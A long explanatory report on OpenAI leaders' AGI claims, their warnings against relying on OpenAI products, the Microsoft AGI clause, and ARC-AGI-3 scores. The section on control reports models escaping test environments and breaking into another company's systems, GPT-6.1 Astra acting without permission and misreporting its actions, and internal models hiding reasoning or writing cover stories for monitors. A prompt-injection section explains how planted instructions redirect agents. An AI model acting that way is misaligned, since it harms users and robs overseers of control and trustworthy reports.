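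Krishna, IBM's chief executive, said on a podcast from The Verge that today's technologies have a 0 to 1% chance of reaching AGI. In the earlier formula, that is a very low value for s, the chance that present methods succeed. He thought combining language models with stored, explicit knowledge might do better, but even then he said only "maybe". He also doubted the finances. At about $80 billion for a one-gigawatt data center, the roughly 100 gigawatts that companies had announced would cost $8 trillion, and he estimated the companies would need about $800 billion in yearly profit just to pay the interest. If he is right, investors could lose a great deal of money even if AGI is possible.

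### What OpenAI's leaders have said since January 2025

In January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. Futurism quoted the claim about AGI and remarked that it suited a company in need of money and computing power. When rumors spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, Altman told fans to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025).

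That same month he called AGI "a very sloppy term". By then OpenAI had described five levels of progress: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, and systems that can do the work of an organization. According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, OpenAI does not label any of the five as AGI, and Altman said that some people would call each one AGI.

Late in 2025 he gave the German newspaper Die Welt a date for a different milestone. According to Fortune, he said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models that do things people cannot. Existing machines, such as calculators, already do some things people cannot, so the prediction depends largely on what counts as "extraordinarily capable".

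In a Forbes profile early in 2026, Altman said "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the magazine he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026) quotes both remarks and reports his estimate that AGI still required "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", but probably no big one.

Brockman was more definite in April, when he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models can go, and that "it is going to go to AGI". By text models he meant the GPT series, which also handles speech and images. OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, Sora, because it did not have enough computing power for both, so the claim also justified a business decision. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something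 by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and said that a company in this field has to make a bet, which suggests less certainty than "definitively answered".

On a podcast released on July 25, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself and progress becomes rapid and hard to control. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently looking for material to help them complete the test. An expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, disputed that the break-in proved Altman's point. A system could be skilled enough at hacking to break into a company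 without being able to improve itself.

On an August 23 podcast, Altman admitted that he had misjudged how fast AI would change the economy. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he had expected it to upend the software industry quickly. In the Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), he blames inertia, since people keep buying from the same companies and using familiar tools, and says that everyone's timelines were too aggressive. In another August interview, for TIME's cover story *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026), he estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a company can build a very capable system years before most businesses reorganize around it.

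Around the start of September, Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". On September 3, OpenAI launched Astra, and Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era".

Altman has since talked more about limits. In mid-September he said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). On November 30, he and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

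Two days later Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). On a podcast released on December 6, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". In July he had described himself as already inside it, so either he had changed his mind or he uses the word loosely. Sanders notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026) that the singularity has no agreed threshold. Altman also told the podcast's hosts that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029.

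### The dispute over Astra

Brockman's claim about Astra was weaker than the headlines suggested. At the press briefing he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people looking back in a few years might date AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. In a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He added that "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold" with the model before Astra, Astra itself or "the next model".

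Brockman's use of the future tense leaves open whether Astra is AGI. He was also predicting how people will use the term. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training. Brockman called that an implementation detail. Brockman cared whether a system adapts to its user as a real learner would, and he didn't mind if it does so by writing notes to itself and reading them later. It is more than a detail under Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system picks up new skills, because such notes may or may not improve that efficiency.

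Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on social media on September 7. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, and he offered no definition.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra equals people at everything, but not a claim based on OpenAI's charter, which requires only that AGI can do most economically valuable work.

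Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the charter itself because it puts economic productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because she thinks nobody has a stable enough definition to measure it against. But her reasoning supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show whether Astra is AGI.

Ben Goertzel told Musser that he could do everything Astra does, but that Astra is faster. This is a considerable concession from a veteran AI researcher. A system that could do everything one expert can do, only faster, would meet several of the definitions in use, including DeepMind's Competent level if the expert's skills were broad enough. Goertzel also finds that Astra lacks a creative spark, which is close to the originality that Hassabis finds missing. Joscha Bach's objection is about efficiency.

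The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models alone will not lead to AGI. He called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" when OpenAI released it in August 2025.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, on the other hand, thinks Brockman's announcement came years late. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. The human brain is an obvious counterexample, because people who lose their language after an injury can often still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. His evidence is that the models of 2023 could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. This shows that the models have a wide range of abilities, but Walsh and Hassabis also require a certain level of performance.

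The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Brockman had cited in Astra's favor, said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Siegler thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term, and that OpenAI should not have been so flippant about a word that would dominate every headline.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a license that covered only systems short of AGI. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached it. These terms were meant to keep such an important technology from belonging to a single investor.

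Under the clause, OpenAI could gain its independence by declaring AGI, while Microsoft would lose access to the most valuable models. The leaked definition based on $100 billion in profits made an early declaration much harder. Altman's claim in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI therefore also bore on the contract. The Verge reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* that it had heard OpenAI planned to combine its language models into one product and call it AGI, perhaps to reach the threshold sooner. At the time, OpenAI was losing money even on its $200-a-month subscriptions.

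In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized as a more conventional company, it and Microsoft agreed on new terms:

- If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.
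- OpenAI would go on sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

The new terms took the decision away from OpenAI's board, but a lot of money still depended on it. The panel would have had to choose among definitions that researchers have argued over for decades. As long as these terms applied, Microsoft had a financial reason to deny that AGI was near. Aivora AI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* (2026) presents Nadella's remark that "I don't think we are anywhere close" as a reply to Altman's claim in Forbes, and the remark fits that interest. Suleyman, who also works for Microsoft, forecast human-level performance on professional tasks at about the same time, but he didn't need to call it AGI.

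In 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again and dropped AGI as a trigger, so Brockman's announcement in September had no legal consequences. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in question. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it, and they give it less weight than one that exposes the speaker to a loss.

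### How much weight the statements deserve

Company leaders see models before outsiders do, along with the results of unpublished experiments. According to Brockman, GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022. OpenAI released it the following March, so insiders had a lead of roughly seven months. Safety checks may have lengthened this delay for later models. Even with a lead of a year, most of a three-year forecast is extrapolation, which outsiders can do as well.

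Insiders have also misjudged how the models they see will affect the world. Brockman knew how good GPT-4 was, but he did not expect the public to want ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test it. Altman made a similar mistake about the software industry. Insiders' private knowledge is a better guide to what the next model can do than to the effects it will have.

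Company leaders also have a financial interest in these predictions, because a belief that AGI is close raises the price investors will pay. In a 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant described how OpenAI, in place of a business model, promised an AI so powerful that it could tell its owners how to make money. By August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026). Musk and Altman accused each other in July of scamming investors, according to a Fortune headline.

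A stock offering also brings legal risk, since American law lets investors sue over false statements of fact. Courts generally excuse vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery. A claim like "Our system outperforms accountants at 90% of their tasks" could be proved false in court, while "Welcome to the AGI era" is too vague for that. Brockman's description of AGI as a "spiritual concept" has the same legal advantage, whether or not he intended it.

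Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such testimony:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement, if AGI is near) / P(statement, if AGI is not near).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is near, and that an executive with chips or shares to sell would announce it 90% of the time if it were near and 75% of the time if it were not. The announcement is only 1.2 times as likely if AGI is near, so it raises the probability to about 55%. Now suppose the executive instead admits that important abilities are missing, and would do so 10% of the time if AGI were near and 40% of the time if it were not. The admission is a quarter as likely if AGI is near, so it lowers the probability from 50% to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an admission against the speaker's interest can be stronger evidence than several confident announcements.

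Several announcements that agree are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Huang was repeating OpenAI's claim about its own model. And people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join companies that try to build it. Brockman left a successful career at the payments company Stripe in 2015, long before capable language models existed, because he already believed in the idea of AGI. His belief may be sincere but owe little to what he has seen since.

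Altman's remark to Forbes about "medium-sized breakthroughs" bears directly on when AGI will arrive. It also went against his interest, because he was withdrawing a bolder claim and telling investors that research with an uncertain outcome was still needed. The remark is old by 2026 standards, though, and some of those breakthroughs may have come since. Hassabis's December admissions are more recent. Google puts its Gemini models into search, maps and email, so it gains nothing when its best-known scientist says such systems fail at basic questions.

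Hassabis's forecast of AGI within three years also makes it harder for him to argue for waiting to legislate, which he favors on the grounds that bad rules are worse than none. Amodei's early dates, by contrast, help him argue that the government should be able to block the release of unsafe models, although the rules would bind Anthropic too.

According to 爱范儿, Altman told TIME that OpenAI had made mistakes and had fallen behind where it wanted to be in both its products and its pretraining research. His admission is credible because it could put off investors before a stock offering. But it concerns OpenAI's position relative to its competitors and is weak evidence about when anyone will reach AGI. His admission about aggressive timelines is similarly weak evidence, since he was talking about how fast businesses change.

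What companies do can be better evidence of their leaders' views than what those leaders say. OpenAI stopped training its stronger models in the summer after the Hugging Face break-in, and in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". A company in second place would be unlikely to do this for publicity alone. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders think their unreleased models are powerful enough to be dangerous. They are weaker evidence of AGI, because a system can be good enough at hacking to be dangerous and still lack the consistency and originality that Hassabis describes.

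The November proposal for shared limits is harder to interpret. The limits would bind those who proposed them, who also gave up some of the story that attracts investors. But the limits would bind their rivals too, and a company that had just described itself as behind would lose less from shared limits than the leading company would.

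## What OpenAI's leaders have said about using their models for important tasks

OpenAI's leaders have forecast AGI within a few years while telling customers not to rely on the company's products for important work. Sam Altman first did so in December 2022, because ChatGPT gave false answers. In 2025 he warned that strangers could trick OpenAI's agents into doing harm. By autumn 2026 the company was holding back a model that finished difficult tasks better than its predecessors, because the model went ahead without permission and was not always honest about what it had done.

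### Warnings about false answers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On December 10 Altman wrote on Twitter that it was "good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness" and added, "It's a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now." According to VentureBeat, he said OpenAI had a lot of work to do on truthfulness and on robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when the wording or circumstances change. He recommended ChatGPT for creative inspiration but advised against relying on it for factual questions.

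The Decoder's *OpenAI founder warns against ChatGPT use for important matters* lists the defects of language models at the time: made-up facts stated with great confidence, no sources, and no indication of how reliable an answer was. The Decoder suspected that Altman was partly managing expectations, but agreed with his warning.

At ChatGPT's launch, Altman also wrote that assistants would soon answer questions and give advice, later go off and do tasks, and eventually discover new knowledge. All of this has since happened. Within days of making these predictions, he also said, correctly, that ChatGPT was unfit for factual questions.

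In June 2023 a journalist in India asked Sam Altman about ChatGPT's answers, and he replied that he trusted them less than anybody else on Earth did. DailyO's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman does not trust ChatGPT blindly* (2023) adds that he always used ChatGPT with web browsing, so that he got links with the answers and could check the sources. Without browsing, ChatGPT had no information about events after September 2021. Altman did not name any uses that people should avoid.

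In March 2024, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman about its most impressive abilities. Altman said it "kind of sucks, relative to where we need to get to". According to Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*, Altman used it as a brainstorming partner, and sometimes to split a long task into steps and help with them. "When that works, which is not very often, it's very magical," he said. He was describing a weakness at long tasks and gave users no warning. He also expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

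In June 2025, Altman said on OpenAI's podcast that people had a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT, which he found interesting because AI hallucinates, meaning that it presents false statements as fact. NDTV's *Don't Trust That Much* quotes him as concluding, "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much."

Four months later he described hallucination mainly as a past problem. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he recalled that users had named ChatGPT their most trusted technology product even when errors were "much more of a problem". He also said that people trust other people far more than AI, even when this is irrational. "The AI doctor is better, but you want the human," he said. He gave no evidence that the AI doctor is better, and may have been thinking of a future one.

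In June Altman thought people trusted AI too much, and in October he thought they trusted it too little. These views are compatible, because an AI system could diagnose better than a doctor on average and still make some errors that a patient would not notice. But a patient who had heard both remarks would not know whether to follow ChatGPT's advice.

In the October interview, the economist Tyler Cowen also asked Altman whether OpenAI's managers could learn what they needed to know about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from GPT-6, which was still in development. Altman doubted that GPT-6 would have "those intangibles" and said the company would keep bringing in human experts. But he expected AI to do 85% of the work of running some division of OpenAI within a "small single-digit number of years", and he wanted OpenAI to be the first big company with an AI chief executive.

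### Warnings about agents that outsiders can trick

In January 2025 OpenAI introduced Operator, an agent that used a web browser and could therefore make mistakes such as sending the wrong email or buying the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, a safety report on the product, identified the risk of mistakes that would be hard to reverse. To reduce this risk, OpenAI designed Operator to refuse high-risk tasks and ask for confirmation before critical actions.

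Its successor, ChatGPT agent, appeared on July 17, 2025, and could research a topic over many steps, use a browser, run code, and make slides and spreadsheets. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, Altman called it "experimental" and advised against using it for important tasks or with a lot of personal information. His main concern was that "bad actors" would trick agents into revealing private data or taking harmful actions, "in ways we can't predict". For example, if a user told the agent to read their email and do whatever was necessary, a malicious message could give it other instructions. He recommended giving an agent only the access it needed for the task.

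This kind of attack is called prompt injection. A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it may obey a sentence that a stranger put in the page. Knowing more facts would not protect the model, because it has to work out whose instructions to follow, which a human assistant usually does without effort.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent, when working in its visual browser, ignored 95% of the irrelevant instructions that testers had planted. It resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data for the attacker, compared with 75% for the version of Operator that ran on the older o3 model. These tests covered the model alone, without the monitoring software and confirmation prompts that OpenAI added to the product.

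OpenAI also trained ChatGPT agent to refuse certain high-stakes work, such as transferring money between accounts, or deciding about someone's housing, job or credit based on highly sensitive personal data. It refused high-stakes financial tasks in 89% of tests, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator. Most of these refusals are not evidence of what the agent can or can't do. A bank transfer takes a few clicks, and the agent could already make purchases if the user confirmed each one. OpenAI ruled out transfers because of the harm an error or a trick could cause.

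Altman defended the release, saying that OpenAI had to begin "learning from contact with reality" while people adopted agents "carefully and slowly". The Decoder objected that with hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users there would almost certainly be victims, and that the user, not OpenAI, would bear responsibility.

Prompt injection was still a problem in later releases. In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch announcement had mostly left the subject to the July system card. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, then published a long post that addressed prompt injection by name. In August 2026 OpenAI released test results for a newer model, GPT-5.6. Attacks made directly through the chat seldom succeeded, but those made through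 tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

### The rules for important decisions

OpenAI's contracts with its users contain warnings similar to those in Altman's informal remarks. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. They must check output before they use or share it. They may not use output about a person to make important decisions about that person, including those about credit, education, employment, housing, insurance, legal matters and medical care.

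OpenAI also has rules on automation. Its *Usage policies*, as they stood in November 2025, banned the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026, extend the ban to "high-stakes actions". These include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The sensitive areas include critical infrastructure, policing, migration, medicine and finance. The broader wording suits products that act as well as make recommendations, because an agent might submit an application or move money without making what a lawyer would call a decision.

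OpenAI has also reworded its rule on professional advice. The 2025 version barred anyone from using its tools to give individual legal, medical or other advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional was suitably involved, according to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson. The 2026 version instead prohibits people from building or offering AI tools that give others such advice without a professional. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their own symptoms does not break this rule, but under the terms of use they must still check the answer and not treat it as a replacement for a doctor's advice. For ordinary users, OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (April 2026) recommends keeping "a human in the loop for important work" and checking important health, legal and financial decisions with a qualified expert.

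But OpenAI sells products for these fields. The table compares what the products are for with the conditions users accept. Most of these conditions come from OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13.

| Product | What OpenAI offers | What the user accepts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for individuals | Answers, advice and help with everyday work | Output may be wrong, and a person must check it |
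| ChatGPT for Healthcare | A workspace for healthcare organizations, which can include patients' health information | Professionals must verify what it tells them and must not rely "primarily or solely" on it for decisions about a patient; they may not use it to analyze medical images, heart traces or genetic sequences |
| ChatGPT for Financial Services | Financial information, some of it from other companies | The output is for information only and is not financial or investment advice |
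| Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents | Scheduling, travel, budgeting, writing code and debugging computer systems | Users are responsible for what their dots do, and must supervise them in proportion to the possible consequences |

In the same service terms, OpenAI says it does not intend any of its services for diagnosing or treating illness, yet it sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals to help with medical work.

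Such wording is poor evidence of what the models can do, because lawyers write it to limit a company's liability. OpenAI provides its consumer services "as is", and caps its liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is more. Sellers of ordinary software use similar terms for programs that work well. The healthcare restrictions closely follow the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 American law that exempts some software for doctors from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices, and it must let doctors review the basis of its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on them. OpenAI would have a legal reason for these restrictions even if its models read heart traces better than cardiologists.

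Similarly, the requirement for human review would make sense even if the models made fewer mistakes than people, because someone who loses a home or a job wants a person to be accountable for it. OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to some of its prohibitions, case by case, if there are suitable safeguards.

### Warnings about models that are hard to control

In August 2026 the warnings began to concern models that were dangerous because they were so capable. OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks, and slowed its release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities "were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people want.

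On September 1 OpenAI said that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but that it would soon release the model broadly. Only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI restricted these abilities because they were too strong, unlike in 2022, when Altman warned people against asking ChatGPT factual questions because it was bad at them.

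Altman explained his concern the next day to Allen (2026), in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. He said that the models were becoming superhuman in many ways, and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected progress on alignment and safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on, but promised "much, much, much more capable models" soon. He did not want to sound "too doomer", he said, because everything had gone "quite well so far". At a preview for important customers, he had described Astra as the first model that would invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

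Around the same time, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published a memo predicting "sovereign agents" that would have no human owner and would not run in any single place where a person could switch them off. In mid-September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning a convincing argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it follows human intentions.

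OpenAI soon had to apply this standard to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On September 28 it announced that it would not release the model. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing challenging tasks from start to finish without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was not reliable enough to release safely, because it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

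Jain told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. A model that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it may also try to get past obstacles that were put there to stop it.

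OpenAI had held back a model before, in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would misuse it, for instance to mass-produce fake news. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the engineer Chip Huyen thought the delay did little good, since others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI worried about what the model itself would do, even for a user with good intentions.

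The older problems remained. A model that misreports its own actions is making false statements, much as ChatGPT did in 2022. A user can look up a historical date, but may have no easy way to check whether an agent ran the tests it claims to have run. An agent that acts without asking can also do more damage when a stranger tricks it.

The day after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Altman introduced dots at the company's developer conference, describing the new agents as "an AI helper that always has your back". He said nothing on stage about the withheld model, according to Huamani (2026) in *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns*, but he did say that there are parts of life "that we cannot and should not automate". According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released at the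 start of the month. OpenAI was therefore not selling the version it had just judged unsafe.

OpenAI was, however, asking people to delegate much more. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as agents that "take on ongoing responsibility" and promises to keep important decisions in the user's hands. Users set rules for what a dot may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts. Keeping important decisions with the user depends on someone knowing in advance which ones will be important. An agent that manages a household budget for months makes many small choices, which together could matter as much as one large payment.

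In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

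The report's sources are anonymous and come from both companies, so it does not show what share of OpenAI's staff holds these views. Still, it agrees with what Jain had said openly about GPT-6.1 Astra. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills wrote that the internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, although recent advances had shocked researchers. So people inside the companies were describing a loss of control over systems that were not yet superintelligent.

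### What the warnings claim

Nearly all of these statements are about a particular product at a particular time, and many are explicitly limited in this way. The 2022 warning was that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT "right now". GPT-4 was described as poor "relative to where we need to get to". ChatGPT agent was described as "experimental", and Altman expected people to adopt such tools as OpenAI learned to measure and reduce the risks. The June 2025 remark has no such limit, but its reason for distrust is hallucination, so it would no longer apply if models stopped hallucinating.

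None of the statements implies that AGI is unreachable. Saying that a product is not fit for important work is a claim about that product. Extending the claim to every future system would require an argument that the defect cannot be repaired, which OpenAI's leaders have not offered. Altman usually predicted better models when he made these statements.

Altman tweeted his warning in December 2022, before GPT-6.1 Astra existed, so it was not about that model. But an outdated warning does not show that a newer model is fit for important work. GPT-6.1 Astra was far more capable than the first ChatGPT, and OpenAI still would not let customers use it.

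Whether a lack of control counts against a claim to AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous and better than people at most paid work. GPT-6.1 Astra was too autonomous, if anything. But doing many jobs well also requires honesty about one's own actions. An accountant who lied about which invoices they had checked would not be outperforming their colleagues, however fast they worked. A test that scores only finished answers might never detect that dishonesty.

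In a New York Times interview on November 18, Altman said that control over the future could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Greg Brockman agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" but differed about the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). TechRadar's *We can't get it back* reports that he sees losing control of the future as one of two ways AI could go "really wrong". Warnings about how much power to give AI would have little point if Altman expected it to remain incapable of using that power.

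## What tests of general ability show, and which abilities are missing

Tests give more direct evidence about AI systems than company leaders' forecasts and warnings do. But general ability is hard to test, because developers can train a model on almost any kind of question once they know it will be on the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, tries to avoid this problem by building tests from tasks that are new to everyone who takes them.

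### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The foundation's latest test consists of short, original video games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and on each turn presses a key, undoes the last move or selects a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out how the game responds, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers, familiar symbols and conventions such as green meaning "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

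Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing center in San Francisco. The designers considered a game for the test only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, though a typical person might fail several.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs:

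level score = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the median number among people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human median gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason about each move for as long as its operator is willing to pay.

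When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. That same month, Jensen Huang told a podcaster that AGI had already been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*).

### Astra's two scores

Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on a set of private games with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% on the same games with a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing memory.

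The harness makes such a difference because a language model keeps no information between requests except what the software around it sends back. Before each move, the model generates private reasoning and then an answer. The standard harness discards the reasoning and keeps only the notes in the answer. OpenAI had studied the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with a running summary, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

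The foundation tested Astra with both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's memory tools, so extra reasoning made little difference once the model could keep track of what it had learned. At the highest effort with those tools, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

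Letting the model remember its earlier thoughts from one move to the next makes the comparison with humans fairer, because the people who set the human baseline remembered theirs. OpenAI's memory tools contain no advice about the games, and the company uses the same features in its ordinary products. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* nevertheless treats the higher score as misleading.

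Other harnesses do deserve suspicion. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games, so they supplied much of the intelligence themselves. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. But even the lower score may be better than an ordinary person's. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, since people who get stuck on a level earn nothing for it. OpenAI has an interest in the result, however, and its estimate appears to be for the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

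Cost is a clearer weakness. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses. Astra would fail any definition of AGI that, like HLMI, requires it to do this task more cheaply than a person. It would also fail LEAP's limit of five times the human cost.

The foundation calls Astra a major milestone but says it is not claiming that the model is AGI. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reason is that each game is a small, closed world with fixed rules and a definite goal, while real problems are often open-ended. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a human or better. The foundation had wrongly expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to solve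 the games.

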